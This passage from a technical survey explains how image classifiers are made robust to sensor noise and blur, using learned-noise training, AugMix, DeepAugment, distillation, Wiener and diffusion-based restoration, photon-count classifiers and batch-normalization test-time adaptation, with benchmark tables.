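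$$\min_f \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(\text{clip}(x + g(z))),\, y\big)\big].$$

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The generator turns Gaussian random numbers into noise. Its filters cover a single pixel, so the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the next, as in shot noise.
2. The program rescales the noise to a fixed size, a typical change of about 0.35 per colour value. Without this limit, the generator could raise the error just by making the noise stronger.
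3. The program adjusts the generator's weights to increase the classifier's error.
4. It then adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the error on a new batch. Half of the batch is clean, 30 percent has noise from the current generator, and 20 percent has noise from saved earlier versions.
5. Every third of an epoch, a new generator trained from scratch against the current classifier replaces the old one.

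The saved versions keep the classifier from losing its tolerance of earlier noise. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 2 points lower.

Rusak and colleagues also measured how much noise it took to change a classifier's answer on a typical image. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the amount was about 0.10 per colour value with Gaussian noise and 0.04 with learned noise. Training with Gaussian noise roughly doubled both amounts. Training against the generator raised them to 0.35 for Gaussian noise and 0.25 for learned noise.

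On the benchmark, this extra tolerance was mostly to noise. Accuracy under shot noise rose to 66 percent, compared with 59 percent after Gaussian training and 27 percent for the ordinary network. Accuracy on the non-noise corruptions rose by only 0.6 points over Gaussian training, and average accuracy on the four blurs did not improve.

A second version of the generator uses 3 × 3 filters in one layer, so neighbouring pixels can have related errors. It did better on snow, which the learned patterns resemble, but slightly worse on blur.

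### AugMix and DeepAugment

Training with noise adds only one kind of corruption to the images. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) instead combines many simple edits, such as shifts and rotations, but leaves out noise, blur and other edits that overlap with ImageNet-C.

For each picture, the program builds three chains of one to three random edits at random strengths. It averages the three results with random weights $w_i$, then blends that average with the original:

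$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

By default, $m$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the original makes up half of the mixture on average. Applying many edits one after another can make a picture unrecognisable. Blending the edited versions with the original keeps the variety, and the result stays closer to the original.

The program makes two such mixtures of each picture and trains with the objective

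$$\ell(p, y) + \frac{\eta}{3}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\big].$$

Here $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's label probabilities for the original and the two mixtures, $M$ is their average, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant η weights the second part of the loss, the consistency loss. The training label is used only for the original picture.

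Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original image, 0.9 for one mixture and 0.3 for the other, and assigns the rest to "dog". The average for "cat" is 0.7, and the consistency loss before weighting is 0.19. This loss would be zero if all three predictions were identical, even if all three were wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of the training method reduced the error of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. The error was 26.9 percent with ordinary training and 17.0 percent when random chains of edits were applied to the training images. Adding the blending step reduced it to 13.1 percent, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the training images.

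AugMix also reduced the average calibration error of four networks on CIFAR-10-C from 23.0 to 8.5 percent. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so it is not directly comparable with the ECE figures given earlier.

DeepAugment passes photographs through networks that normally enlarge or compress images, but with their weights randomly altered. The output usually shows the same object with odd textures, colours or smears that no simple formula describes. One version of the code in *The Many Faces of Robustness* draws new alterations about once every 20 pictures.

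The next table compares these methods on ResNet-50. The last two rows come from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, and the others come from Rusak and colleagues. Lower is better for every measure except clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Shot noise | Defocus | Glass blur | Motion blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 77 | 82 | 75 | 89 | 78 | 80 |
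| Gaussian noise, $s$ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 64 | 46 | 65 | 75 | 72 | 74 |
| Learned noise, single pixels | 76.0% | 62 | 38 | 65 | 77 | 72 | 75 |
| Learned noise, 3 × 3 pixels | 76.1% | 63 | 40 | 68 | 78 | 73 | 77 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 65 | 66 | 64 | 79 | 59 | 64 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 60 | 50 | 59 | 73 | 65 | 76 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 54 | 45 | 50 | 64 | 50 | 61 |

Classifiers trained with Gaussian noise, learned noise or AugMix all have a mean corruption error (mCE) between 62 and 65. Learned noise gives far higher accuracy than AugMix on images with shot noise, but lower accuracy on images with motion blur.

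Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gives the lowest error on every type of blur, and only the two learned-noise networks have lower error on shot noise. The combination's defocus score of 50 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 59 percent, compared with 39 percent for the ordinary network and 57 percent for the much larger network trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

The AugMix paper itself reports an mCE of 68.4 against a baseline of 80.6, so the improvement is about 12 points, as in the table.

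### Training on lens blur

Unlike these methods, OpticsAugment deliberately imitates a lens by blurring training images with the lens-fault patterns from OpticsBench. Müller and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories. For a ResNeXt-50, accuracy rose by an average of 21.7 percentage points on OpticsBench and by 6.8 points on the common corruptions. These gains can't be converted into mCE values on the full ImageNet, because an easier task with a tenth of the categories may respond differently.

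The gain is larger on blur similar to the training blur. For a harder test, Müller and colleagues built another set of lens patterns, with reddish and greenish colour errors, and kept it out of training. OpticsAugment also improved accuracy on these patterns for all four kinds of network they tested. Because the new patterns still describe lens faults, this shows transfer only within one family of blurs. Such transfer is useful for real cameras, whose exact PSFs are rarely known.

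### Similarity between training and test

Even simple shifts, which ImageNet-C's rules permit in training, can imitate one of its blurs. Averaging a picture with a copy shifted by $d$ pixels gives a double image, which multiplies the contrast of stripes with frequency $f$ along that direction by

$$|\cos(\pi f d)|.$$

Averaging an image with a copy shifted by two pixels removes stripes that repeat every four pixels in the direction of the shift. Unlike a true blur, this keeps stripes that repeat every two pixels at full contrast, but blending in more copies with other shifts weakens those too. AugMix can produce such blends although it has no blur operation.

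In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on overlaid geometric edits did much better under motion blur than the ordinary network, while networks trained on colour edits did no better. Rusak and colleagues had already noticed that one of AugMix's colour edits resembles JPEG compression.

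To measure the similarity, Mintun and colleagues represented each edit or corruption $t$ by a list of numbers $h(t)$, the average change it causes in a clean-trained network's last hidden layer. The minimal sample distance is

$$\min_{a}\; \big\|h(a) - \overline{h(c)}\big\|,$$

where $a$ runs over 100,000 sampled augmentations and the bar denotes an average over samples of the corruption $c$.

The formula uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one because a few similar examples are often enough. When a classifier was trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. This suggests that a designer can include modest shares of several degradations in the training set and keep most of the benefit of each.

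Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 subsets of nine simple edits. The rank correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but not for brightness. The experiment supports more than a correlation because the researchers controlled which edits each network received. Adding horizontal shifts reduced the distance to motion blur and the error on it, but had little effect on the distance to impulse noise.

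They then chose new corruptions very different from those in the benchmark. Methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on the new corruptions than on the benchmark's, though some still beat ordinary training. Laugros and colleagues found similar results when they added borders to images or covered squares within them.

Similarity between the training and test corruptions does not explain every gain. Training on images with Gaussian noise helped with defocus, although the two look nothing alike. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix also reduced errors on real blurry photographs, but only by about a third as much as on artificially blurred images.

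*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on how close the altered images are to their originals. In its tests, every augmentation method that produced some images near the originals improved overall robustness. AugMix produced many such images and was among the best methods. StyleAug, which repaints images in other styles, produced none and did not improve robustness.

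That last result seems at odds with Stylized-ImageNet, which lowered ResNet-50's shot-noise error when combined with ordinary images in training. The ordinary images may have served as the nearby examples. Both explanations could also be right, since one concerns the distance to the test corruption and the other the distance to the clean image.

The similarity objection matters less for someone with a particular camera than for a benchmark. If they know roughly what noise and blur the camera produces, training on similar noise and blur is what they need.

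### Clean accuracy and training time

Training on degraded images reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly if the training set includes a suitable share of clean images. VGG-16 lost 0.3 points of top-5 accuracy after training on four defocus radii. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 lost 0.2 points with Gaussian noise and 0.1 with the single-pixel noise generator. AugMix raised clean accuracy, but combining the 3 × 3 noise generator with stylized images reduced it from 76.1 to 74.1 percent.

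The loss can be larger for other tasks and image sizes. In the 2016 blur study, training on blur lowered VGG-16's accuracy on sharp images by nearly 3 points when the images were enlarged to 512 pixels. The researchers also tested a program that marks which pixels belong to each object. At the strongest defocus, training on blur raised its score from 23 to 43 percent, still far below the 68 percent it reached on sharp images. Blur mixes the light on both sides of an object's outline, so it does more harm when the program has to find that outline.

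Training time varies much more across these methods than accuracy on clean images does. Adapting VGG-16 to blur took three epochs. Training ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise took 30 to 90 epochs, and training on learned noise took 80, plus the time to repeatedly train new noise generators. AugMix training started from scratch and ran for 180 epochs, with three versions of each picture passed through the network, so it took roughly as much computation as 540 ordinary epochs. The extra training doesn't slow the finished classifier, which runs as fast as the original.

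### Distillation for pretrained transformers

Few users can retrain a large vision transformer from scratch, so recent work starts from a finished model. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, used distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the internal representations of another, the teacher. Both begin as identical copies of DINO, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled pictures. The teacher receives a clean picture and never changes. The student receives a noisy or blurred version of the same picture, and training reduces

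$$\|h_S - h_T\|^2 + \frac{1}{196}\sum_{j=1}^{196}\|h_{S,j} - h_{T,j}\|^2 + 50\,L_{\text{att}}.$$

The first term compares the two networks' embeddings of the whole picture. The second compares their embeddings of its 196 patches, so that the student also preserves the picture's layout. $L_{\text{att}}$ compares how much weight each network gives to each patch when it forms the embedding of the whole picture. This stage needs no labels. Alexis and colleagues then trained the student further on labelled, degraded pictures.

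The degradations were severe: Gaussian noise with $s$ = 0.3 or 0.5, and Gaussian blur with σ = 5 or 9 pixels in images 224 pixels wide. The blur kernels end at two standard deviations, which reduces the effective blur widths to about 4.5 and 8 pixels. The wider blur still exceeds ImageNet-C's maximum of 6 pixels.

On ImageNet-100, the teacher-student method was the most accurate in most settings, particularly under noise and blur. It beat the same transformer trained directly on labelled, degraded images, which suggests that the teacher's representations of clean images carry information that the labels alone do not. The student also had an extra stage of training, which could account for some of its lead. A second competing method used a CLIP ResNet, so any difference in accuracy could come from the network as well as the training method.

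The extra stage takes fairly little compute: 25 epochs on 130,000 pictures, about as many images as three epochs of the full ImageNet, on two workstation graphics cards. But Alexis and colleagues trained a separate student for each degradation and tested it on the same type and strength, so a camera with changing light and focus would need several students or a broader mixture of degradations in training. The method also needs a clean counterpart for every degraded training picture. In practice that means adding simulated noise and blur that are close enough to the real camera's.

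## Restoring the image or classifying raw photon counts

Restoration software removes noise or blur from an image before the clean-trained classifier labels it, so the classifier itself does not have to be retrained. The same software can serve several classifiers, including ones that cannot be retrained. Restoration cannot recover information about the label that the degraded image has lost, but it can make the image more like those the classifier learned from.

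### Why deblurring multiplies noise

A Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast at each spatial frequency by the MTF, written here as $H(f)$. Dividing by $H(f)$ undoes the blur but amplifies the shot noise, which enters after the blur. At σ = 1 pixel, stripes with a frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel keep 0.72 percent of their contrast, and the noise at that frequency grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{H(0.5)} = e^{2\pi^2 (0.5)^2} \approx 139.$$

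Over the whole image, the standard deviation of independent pixel noise and the rounding error of an ordinary image file both grow about 1,000-fold.

A denoiser suppresses the high frequencies that a deblurrer has to strengthen. The simplest way to reduce noise, averaging neighbouring pixels, also blurs the image.

### The Wiener filter

The Wiener filter, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, finds the best compromise at each frequency. Suppose that clean images have an average power $P$ at some frequency and that the noise has power $N$. Multiplying the blurred, noisy image by $W$ at that frequency leaves an expected squared error of

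$$(1 - WH)^2 P + W^2 N.$$

The first term is the image detail that the filter distorts or fails to restore, and the second is the noise that remains. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$W = \frac{H}{H^2 + N/P}.$$

$W$ is close to $1/H$ where noise is weak, so the filter undoes the blur there, but $W$ stays small where noise is stronger than what is left of the image after blurring. The table is for a blur of σ = 1 and $P/N$ = 100 at every frequency, which gives the original stripes ten times the amplitude of the noise.

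| Stripe period | Contrast after blur | Noise gain, plain division | Noise gain, Wiener | Contrast after Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 73% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 98% |
| 4 pixels | 29% | 3.4 | 3.1 | 89% |
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | 139 | 0.7 | 0.5% |

The filter restores most of the contrast of the four-pixel stripes but does not restore the two-pixel stripes. Plain division would restore the two-pixel stripes, but the noise would be 14 times as strong as the stripes.

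The power $P$ is an average over many photographs, which usually have little fine detail, so a picture with unusually strong fine stripes loses more of them than necessary. Denoisers such as non-local means and BM3D adapt to the picture by finding and combining similar patches from different places, which blurs edges less than averaging neighbours does.

### Cleaner images, wrong labels

Engineers usually score restoration by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for brightness between 0 and 1 is

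$$10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

decibels. A high PSNR does not guarantee that the detail a classifier needs has survived. Suppose a noisy patch could equally well show either of two black-and-white textures, one the negative of the other. A restorer that picks one at random has an average squared error of 0.5, or 3 decibels. One that paints the patch an even grey has an error of 0.25, or 6 decibels. The grey patch scores better although it contains no texture at all.

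In *One Photon, Many Worlds*, Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe how a network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of all the clean images that fit its input. When those images differ, their average is blurred and may look unlike any clean photograph, in which case the restorer replaces one shift between the classifier's training and test images with another. A restorer that fills in sharp detail avoids the blur, but the detail may belong to the wrong category.

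*Dirty Pixels* measured the effect on its simulated phone pictures. The table gives Inception-v4's top-1 accuracy, which was 80.2 percent on the original images. "Off-axis" and "edge" refer to the lens blur in those parts of the picture. Half-quadratic splitting (HQS) is a conventional method that removes noise and blur together.

| Method | 3 lux | 6 lux | 6 lux, off-axis blur | 6 lux, edge blur |
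|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 45.5% | 63.6% | 61.1% | 37.7% |
| Non-local means | 32.2% | 56.0% | – | – |
| BM3D | 47.4% | 67.0% | – | – |
| HQS | – | – | 48.6% | 36.2% |
| Classifier retrained, no restoration | 64.5% | 73.2% | 68.3% | 61.0% |
| Restorer and classifier trained together | 69.6% | 74.8% | 71.1% | 66.0% |

Compared with no restoration, non-local means lowered accuracy at both light levels, and HQS lowered it under both blurs. BM3D was the only conventional restoration method that helped, raising accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Retraining the classifier on the degraded images helped far more in every condition.

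This comparison excludes the study's harshest setting, 3 lux with edge blur, where the untreated network's accuracy fell to 19.7 percent. The drop of about 60 percent that the paper reports is therefore in percentage points.

### Training the restorer with the classifier

The last row of the table comes from a single network that restores the image and then classifies it with Inception-v4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce classification errors, so the restored image no longer has to look good to people.

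Its central step resembles a Wiener filter. For a symmetric PSF, the restored image at each frequency is

$$\hat{X} = \frac{r\,H\,Y + \sum_i \overline{C_i}\, Z_i}{r\,H^2 + \sum_i |C_i|^2},$$

where $Y$ is the degraded image, $C_i$ are 24 learned filters, $r$ is a learned weight, and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. $Z_i$ are the filters' responses after a small network has cleaned them. Without the $Z_i$, this is the Wiener filter with $\sum_i |C_i|^2/r$ in place of $N/P$. For noise without blur, the program first applies the generalized Anscombe transform. It omits the transform for blurred images, because a square root would turn the blur into something other than a convolution.

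Images from the jointly trained restorer had more noise and a lower PSNR than those from conventional methods, but they kept more fine detail. In one example, Inception-v4 labelled a noisy photograph of jelly beans "library", then "vending machine" after BM3D had smoothed it. The joint network recovered the texture of the beans and classified the picture as "confection".

Joint training beat retraining alone by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Most of the benefit still came from training the classifier on degraded images, which accounts for 19 of the 24 points gained at 3 lux. The joint network also had extra layers and a restorer already trained on other pictures, which may explain part of its lead. It took three to five days to train on four graphics cards, compared with one day for Inception-v4 alone. Each network works for one noise level and one PSF, so a phone would need several networks, or one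 that takes the noise level as an input.

### A teacher for raw photon counts

Gnanasambandam and Chan trained a classifier on the raw output of their quanta image sensor, with no separate restoration. They simulated the training images in four steps:

1. A colour mosaic keeps only the red, green or blue value at each pixel.
2. A gain sets the average light level at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 photons per pixel, and the program adds a little dark current.
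3. The program draws a Poisson count for each pixel and adds read noise of 0.25 electrons.
4. A converter rounds the result to a whole number from 0 to 31.

Training uses a fixed, clean-trained teacher and a student, as Alexis and colleagues later did for transformers, but it uses labels from the start. Both networks are copies of VGG-16, and the student receives the photon counts through two extra layers, which turn the mosaic into an ordinary colour image. With $x$ for the clean image and $x''$ for the counts, training minimises

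$$\ell\big(f(x''), y\big) + \kappa \sum_j \frac{1}{N_j}\,\big\|h_T^{\,j}(x) - h_S^{\,j}(x'')\big\|^2.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The second compares the features $h$ of teacher and student at several layers, where $N_j$ is the number of features in layer $j$ and κ sets the term's weight. The student learns to remove the effect of noise from its features, so it doesn't need to produce a clean picture.

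The tests used two datasets, each with ten categories. One contained 13,000 ImageNet pictures of easily distinguished animals. The other contained 1,919 pictures of dog breeds, of which 1,148 were used for training and 479 for testing. All of the methods used for comparison also had VGG-16 as the classifier. One placed a ready-made denoiser in front of the classifier. Another, the Restoration Network, trained the denoiser to work with a fixed classifier already trained on clean images. A third trained the denoiser and classifier together, as in *Dirty Pixels*.

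On the dog breeds at 1 photon per pixel, the student reached 62.7 percent accuracy, and joint training with the same two-layer front end reached 53.9 percent. At 0.25 photons, the Restoration Network reached 35.6 percent, while a VGG-16 retrained on the counts reached 42.1 percent. So adapting the classifier mattered more than adapting the denoiser, as it did for the phone pictures. The paper gives two figures for the student at 0.25 photons, 48.6 and 52.1 percent, possibly because they come from versions with different front ends. With ResNet-50 or Inception v3 in place of VGG-16, the student gained about 6 points over simple retraining, close to the 6.5 points it gained with VGG-16.

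With 479 test pictures, each of these accuracies has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the 9-point lead over joint training is unlikely to be chance. But the training set was tiny, and the jointly trained network overfitted. Its validation loss fell and then rose while its training loss kept falling. The teacher seems to have prevented this overfitting, so its advantage could be smaller with a million training pictures.

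With the same training method, the quanta sensor's accuracy lead over a simulated conventional sensor grew as the light dimmed, from 3.1 percentage points at 4 photons per pixel to 23.1 at 0.25 photons per pixel. The signal-to-noise formula for a pixel with read noise gives a similar pattern. Raising the read noise from 0.25 to 2 electrons divides the signal-to-noise ratio by 1.4 at 4 photons and by 3.7 at 0.25 photons.

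Gnanasambandam and Chan then used a prototype camera to photograph animal pictures on a computer screen, and classified the photographs with networks trained only on simulated counts. The student consistently beat joint training, and the quanta sensor beat a commercial camera at equal photon counts. These results show that the simulation carries over to a real sensor. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the test used only 30 pictures at each light level, so one picture changes the accuracy by 3.3 points.

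### Digits on a real single-photon camera

A larger test of the same kind used a single-photon avalanche diode (SPAD) camera, whose pixels record only whether at least one photon arrived during each very short frame. In *Accurate Simulation Pipeline for Passive Single-Photon Imaging*, Suonsivu, Salmela and colleagues (2026) printed 256 handwritten digits from MNIST and photographed them in 100 frames of 10 microseconds each. They trained their classifier, a small convolutional network called LeNet, only on simulated SPAD pictures, then gave it the sum of the real frames without further processing.

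| Room light | Trained at one light level | Trained at all light levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 lux | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 lux | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| 20 lux | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| 30 lux | 91.8% | 91.8% |

Accuracy on the original files of the same digits was 96.6 percent. Training on a range of light levels made the classifier almost insensitive to the light in the room, but even at 30 lux its accuracy on the photographed digits was about 5 points lower than on the files. More photons alone would probably not close this gap, because real sensors have "hot" pixels that fire without light, and printing and photographing the digits changes them in other ways.

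SPAD cameras can also record when each photon arrived. In simulations, Suonsivu and colleagues compared six ways of turning the data into an image, and five gave nearly the same accuracy. The exception estimated brightness from the time between the first and last photons, which is unreliable when few photons arrive.

### Diffusion models as restorers

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove Gaussian noise of every strength. Image generators start it on pure noise and let it remove the noise in many small steps until a picture appears. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, instead start from a degraded picture $x'$ with extra noise:

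$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. The extra noise hides the corruption along with fine detail. The model has learned only from clean ImageNet photographs, so removing the noise step by step moves the picture towards photographs of that kind. The method needs no examples of the corruption.

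Too much extra noise hides the object along with the corruption, and too little leaves the corruption in place. Gao and colleagues therefore guide the restoration after each step. The program shrinks and re-enlarges both the degraded picture and the model's current estimate of the clean one, which leaves only their coarse structure. It then adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference between these coarse versions. Finally, the classifier processes both the degraded and the restored picture, and the program averages the resulting probabilities.

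The next table gives average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5. Swin is a family of vision transformers, and ConvNeXt is a family of convolutional networks.

| Classifier | Degraded picture | Restored picture | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
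| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

Restoration alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 10 points but lowered the accuracy of the two largest classifiers, whose entire improvement came from averaging. A classifier that already tolerates a corruption gains little when the corruption is removed, and the restorer's errors still reduce its accuracy.

Noise was much easier to remove than blur. When ResNet-50 classified only the restored pictures, guidance raised its accuracy from 19.5 to 48.7 percent under shot noise but lowered it from 13.9 to 12.0 percent under frosted-glass blur.

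The reason may lie in which spatial frequencies survive shrinking. Shrinking by a factor of 4 keeps detail up to about 1/8 cycle per pixel. A Gaussian blur with σ = 4 leaves less than 1 percent of the contrast at that frequency, so guidance forces the restored picture to lack that detail too. Shrinking by a factor of 8 keeps detail only up to 1/16 cycle per pixel, where the same blur leaves 29 percent of the contrast. Gao and colleagues found that this coarser guidance raised accuracy under glass blur from 12.0 to 19.7 percent but lowered it under shot noise from 48.7 to 40.4 percent, so neither factor was better for both.

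The method also failed on fog and low contrast, which alter the coarse structure that guidance preserves. On a second set of corruptions, chosen to differ from ImageNet-C's, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.6 points but slightly lowered Swin-T's and ConvNeXt-T's. It can also add details that were not in the original to a clean image, as it did with a photograph of a peacock.

Restoring one picture took 13.5 seconds on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. At that rate, 50,000 pictures take almost eight days. A faster way of choosing the steps cut the time to 2.4 seconds but lowered the average accuracy of ResNet-50 from 29.7 to 27.0 percent. Later work has also aimed to reduce the time, including *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024). Lee and colleagues also describe gQIR, a 2026 method that turns a pretrained diffusion model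 into a one-step restorer for single-photon images.

### Many possible images from a few photons

Lee and colleagues replace the artificial Gaussian noise of a diffusion model with the noise of the SPAD camera. Adding up $n$ frames gives each pixel a count between 0 and $n$. Discarding frames at random makes the picture noisier in exactly the way a shorter exposure would. If a pixel has 3 detections in 100 frames, keeping 20 of those frames at random leaves 0.6 detections on average.

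Their network learns to reverse this by adding frames back. Starting from 10 frames, for example, it estimates each pixel's detection probability, draws the missing detections at random, and continues in stages up to 10,000 frames. Because the draws are random, repeating the process on the same input gives different pictures. The pictures differ where the detected photons leave the image ambiguous and match elsewhere.

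In the simulated tests on digits and QR codes, the brightest pixels detected about 0.01 photons per frame. A digit classifier trained on nearly noise-free pictures was more than 99 percent accurate on pictures restored from 250 frames, or about 2.5 photons in a white pixel. A standard QR code reader worked reliably on pictures restored from about 100 frames, or 1 photon in a white pixel. Without restoration, it needed about 5,000 frames. At the 100,000 frames per second that current SPAD cameras reach, restoration reduces the exposure from 50 milliseconds to 1 millisecond, which matters for scanning parcels on a moving belt.

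The 50-fold saving is relative to a reader designed for clean QR codes, and a reader trained on photon counts might also need fewer frames. QR codes are also easy to restore, since they all share a rigid layout. Lee and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of picture, using images no larger than 224 × 224 pixels, and expect natural scenes to need much more computation. They say recognition becomes reliable at 20 to 50 frames across tasks, although in their results for QR codes and edge direction the threshold is closer to 100.

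Their experiment with faces shows how invented detail can mislead an automatic check. A program that locates eyes, noses and mouths found them in every restored picture, but failed on the unrestored counts until there were 10,000 frames. Finding a face in a restored picture proves little, because the restoration model was trained only on faces and produces one from any input. The positions of the features are better evidence, and these were mostly stable from about 20 frames, or 2 photons in the brightest pixels. Finer details of the eyes, mouth and hair needed more frames to become stable, so a restored portrait can have the correct pose but show another person's features.

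## Adapting a trained model to unlabelled degraded images

A camera that takes dim or blurry pictures soon collects thousands of them. Even without labels, these pictures show how the camera's noise and blur change a network's activations. Test-time adaptation uses them to adjust a trained network while it is in use. Developers who still have the labelled clean training images can instead retrain the network on those and the unlabelled degraded images together.

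### New batch normalization statistics

The simplest adaptation leaves the trained weights alone. Schneider and colleagues replaced the batch normalization statistics, which describe clean images, with the means and variances of corrupted images. Small batches give unreliable estimates, so the researchers blended the two sets:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N\mu_s + n\mu_t}{N+n}, \qquad \bar{v} = \frac{N v_s + n v_t}{N+n}.$$

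Here $\mu_s$ and $v_s$ are the stored mean and variance, and $\mu_t$ and $v_t$ are computed from a batch of $n$ corrupted images. The stored values are weighted as if they came from $N$ images. With $N$ = 0, the layer uses only the batch statistics.

In the earlier example, the edge filter's average rectified response on clean images was 0 for flat grey patches and 0.25 for one-pixel stripes. Suppose half the patches are flat and half striped, and treat each average as a single activation. The stored mean and standard deviation are then both 0.125. Strong shot noise raises the two responses to 0.23 and 0.31, which have a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The table gives the responses after normalization.

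| Patches | Statistics | Flat grey | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Stored | −1 | 1 |
| Noisy | Stored | 0.84 | 1.48 |
| Noisy | Blended, $N$ = 16, $n$ = 8 | 0.54 | 1.31 |
| Noisy | Blended, $N$ = 16, $n$ = 64 | −0.17 | 1.04 |
| Noisy | New only | −1 | 1 |
| Blurred | Stored | −1 | −1 |
| Blurred | New only | 0 | 0 |

With the stored statistics, later layers receive values that indicate stripes for both noisy patches. The new statistics restore the original values exactly, and blending the stored statistics with those from 64 noisy images is enough to bring the flat patch's value back below zero. The blurred patches remain identical to each other whichever statistics the layer uses.

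On ImageNet-C, adaptation with batches of eight images lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 65.0. Using all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity lowered the mCE to 62.2 and raised average accuracy from 39.2 to 50.7 percent. Using 32 images was enough for most of this gain. Blending matters most for the smallest batches. With a single image, the mCE was 117.8 at $N$ = 1, which is worse than AlexNet, and 71.4 at $N$ = 16.

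Adaptation also improves models already trained on altered images. It lowered the mCE from 65.3 to 51.0 for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, and from 53.6 to 45.4 for one trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix.

Adaptation reduced error more on noise than on blur, as in the edge-filter example. The ordinary ResNet-50's average error fell from 73.3 to 58.4 percent on the three noises, and from 64.9 to 55.7 percent on the main benchmark's four blurs. On Gaussian blur, which is not one of those four, it fell only from 58.1 to 57.4 percent. Defocus resembles Gaussian blur, so much of the gain on the four blurs probably came from frosted glass, motion and zoom.

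Networks with very large training sets gained almost nothing from adaptation. Adaptation improved a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. The same design, pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, went from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so many pictures already removes much of the difference in means and variances between clean and corrupted images.

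The method also assumes that the images in a batch share a corruption. When the researchers shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1 to 60.9 percent. They also advise shuffling the categories, because the statistics of a batch that contains only cats reflect the features of cats as well as the noise. A wildlife camera can't control the order in which animals appear, but it can keep a running average of the statistics over many pictures. According to the paper, this works nearly as well as using statistics from the full set of images, even when the images arrive one at a time.

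A running average has to be updated as the light changes, so a camera that adapts at night needs to restore its daytime statistics in the morning. Networks with statistics from noisy images misclassified 93.6 percent of clean images, averaged over the three noise types and five severities, compared with about 24 percent for the original network.

### Drift as a warning sign

The change in the statistics can also help to estimate how much accuracy a network has lost. For one group of activations, Schneider and colleagues measured the drift $D$ as

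$$D^2 = \frac{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{v_s} + \left(1-\sqrt{\frac{v_t}{v_s}}\right)^2,$$

a normalized form of the Wasserstein distance. The first term is the shift of the mean, and the second is the change in spread. They averaged the drift over the network's layers and compared it with the error rate for each corruption and severity. Within each family of corruptions, the error rose almost in a straight line with the drift.

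A line fitted to the five severities of speckle noise predicted ResNet-50's error on the three main noises to within 5.8 percentage points on average. A line fitted to Gaussian blur was off by 11 points on the four main blurs, and it predicted an average error of 54.5 percent when the actual average was 64.9 percent. Drift could therefore give a rough warning of errors for a camera with no labelled test pictures, though the warning would be better for noise than for blur.

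This relationship is a correlation, but the adaptation experiment is stronger evidence that drift causes some of the errors, because correcting the statistics reduced them. Drift cannot cause all of the errors. In the edge-filter example, $D$ is similar for the noisy patches (1.34) and the blurred ones (1.41), but new statistics help only with the noise. Batch normalization is not the root of the problem either, since ResNet-50s trained without it had mCEs of about 72, better than the unadapted network but much worse than the adapted one.

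### Tent

After normalization, each layer multiplies its activations by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues introduced a method in 2020, called Tent, that also adapts these two sets of numbers. Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*. For each batch of unlabelled images:

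1. The network normalizes its activations with the statistics of the batch and calculates label probabilities $p_k$ for each image.
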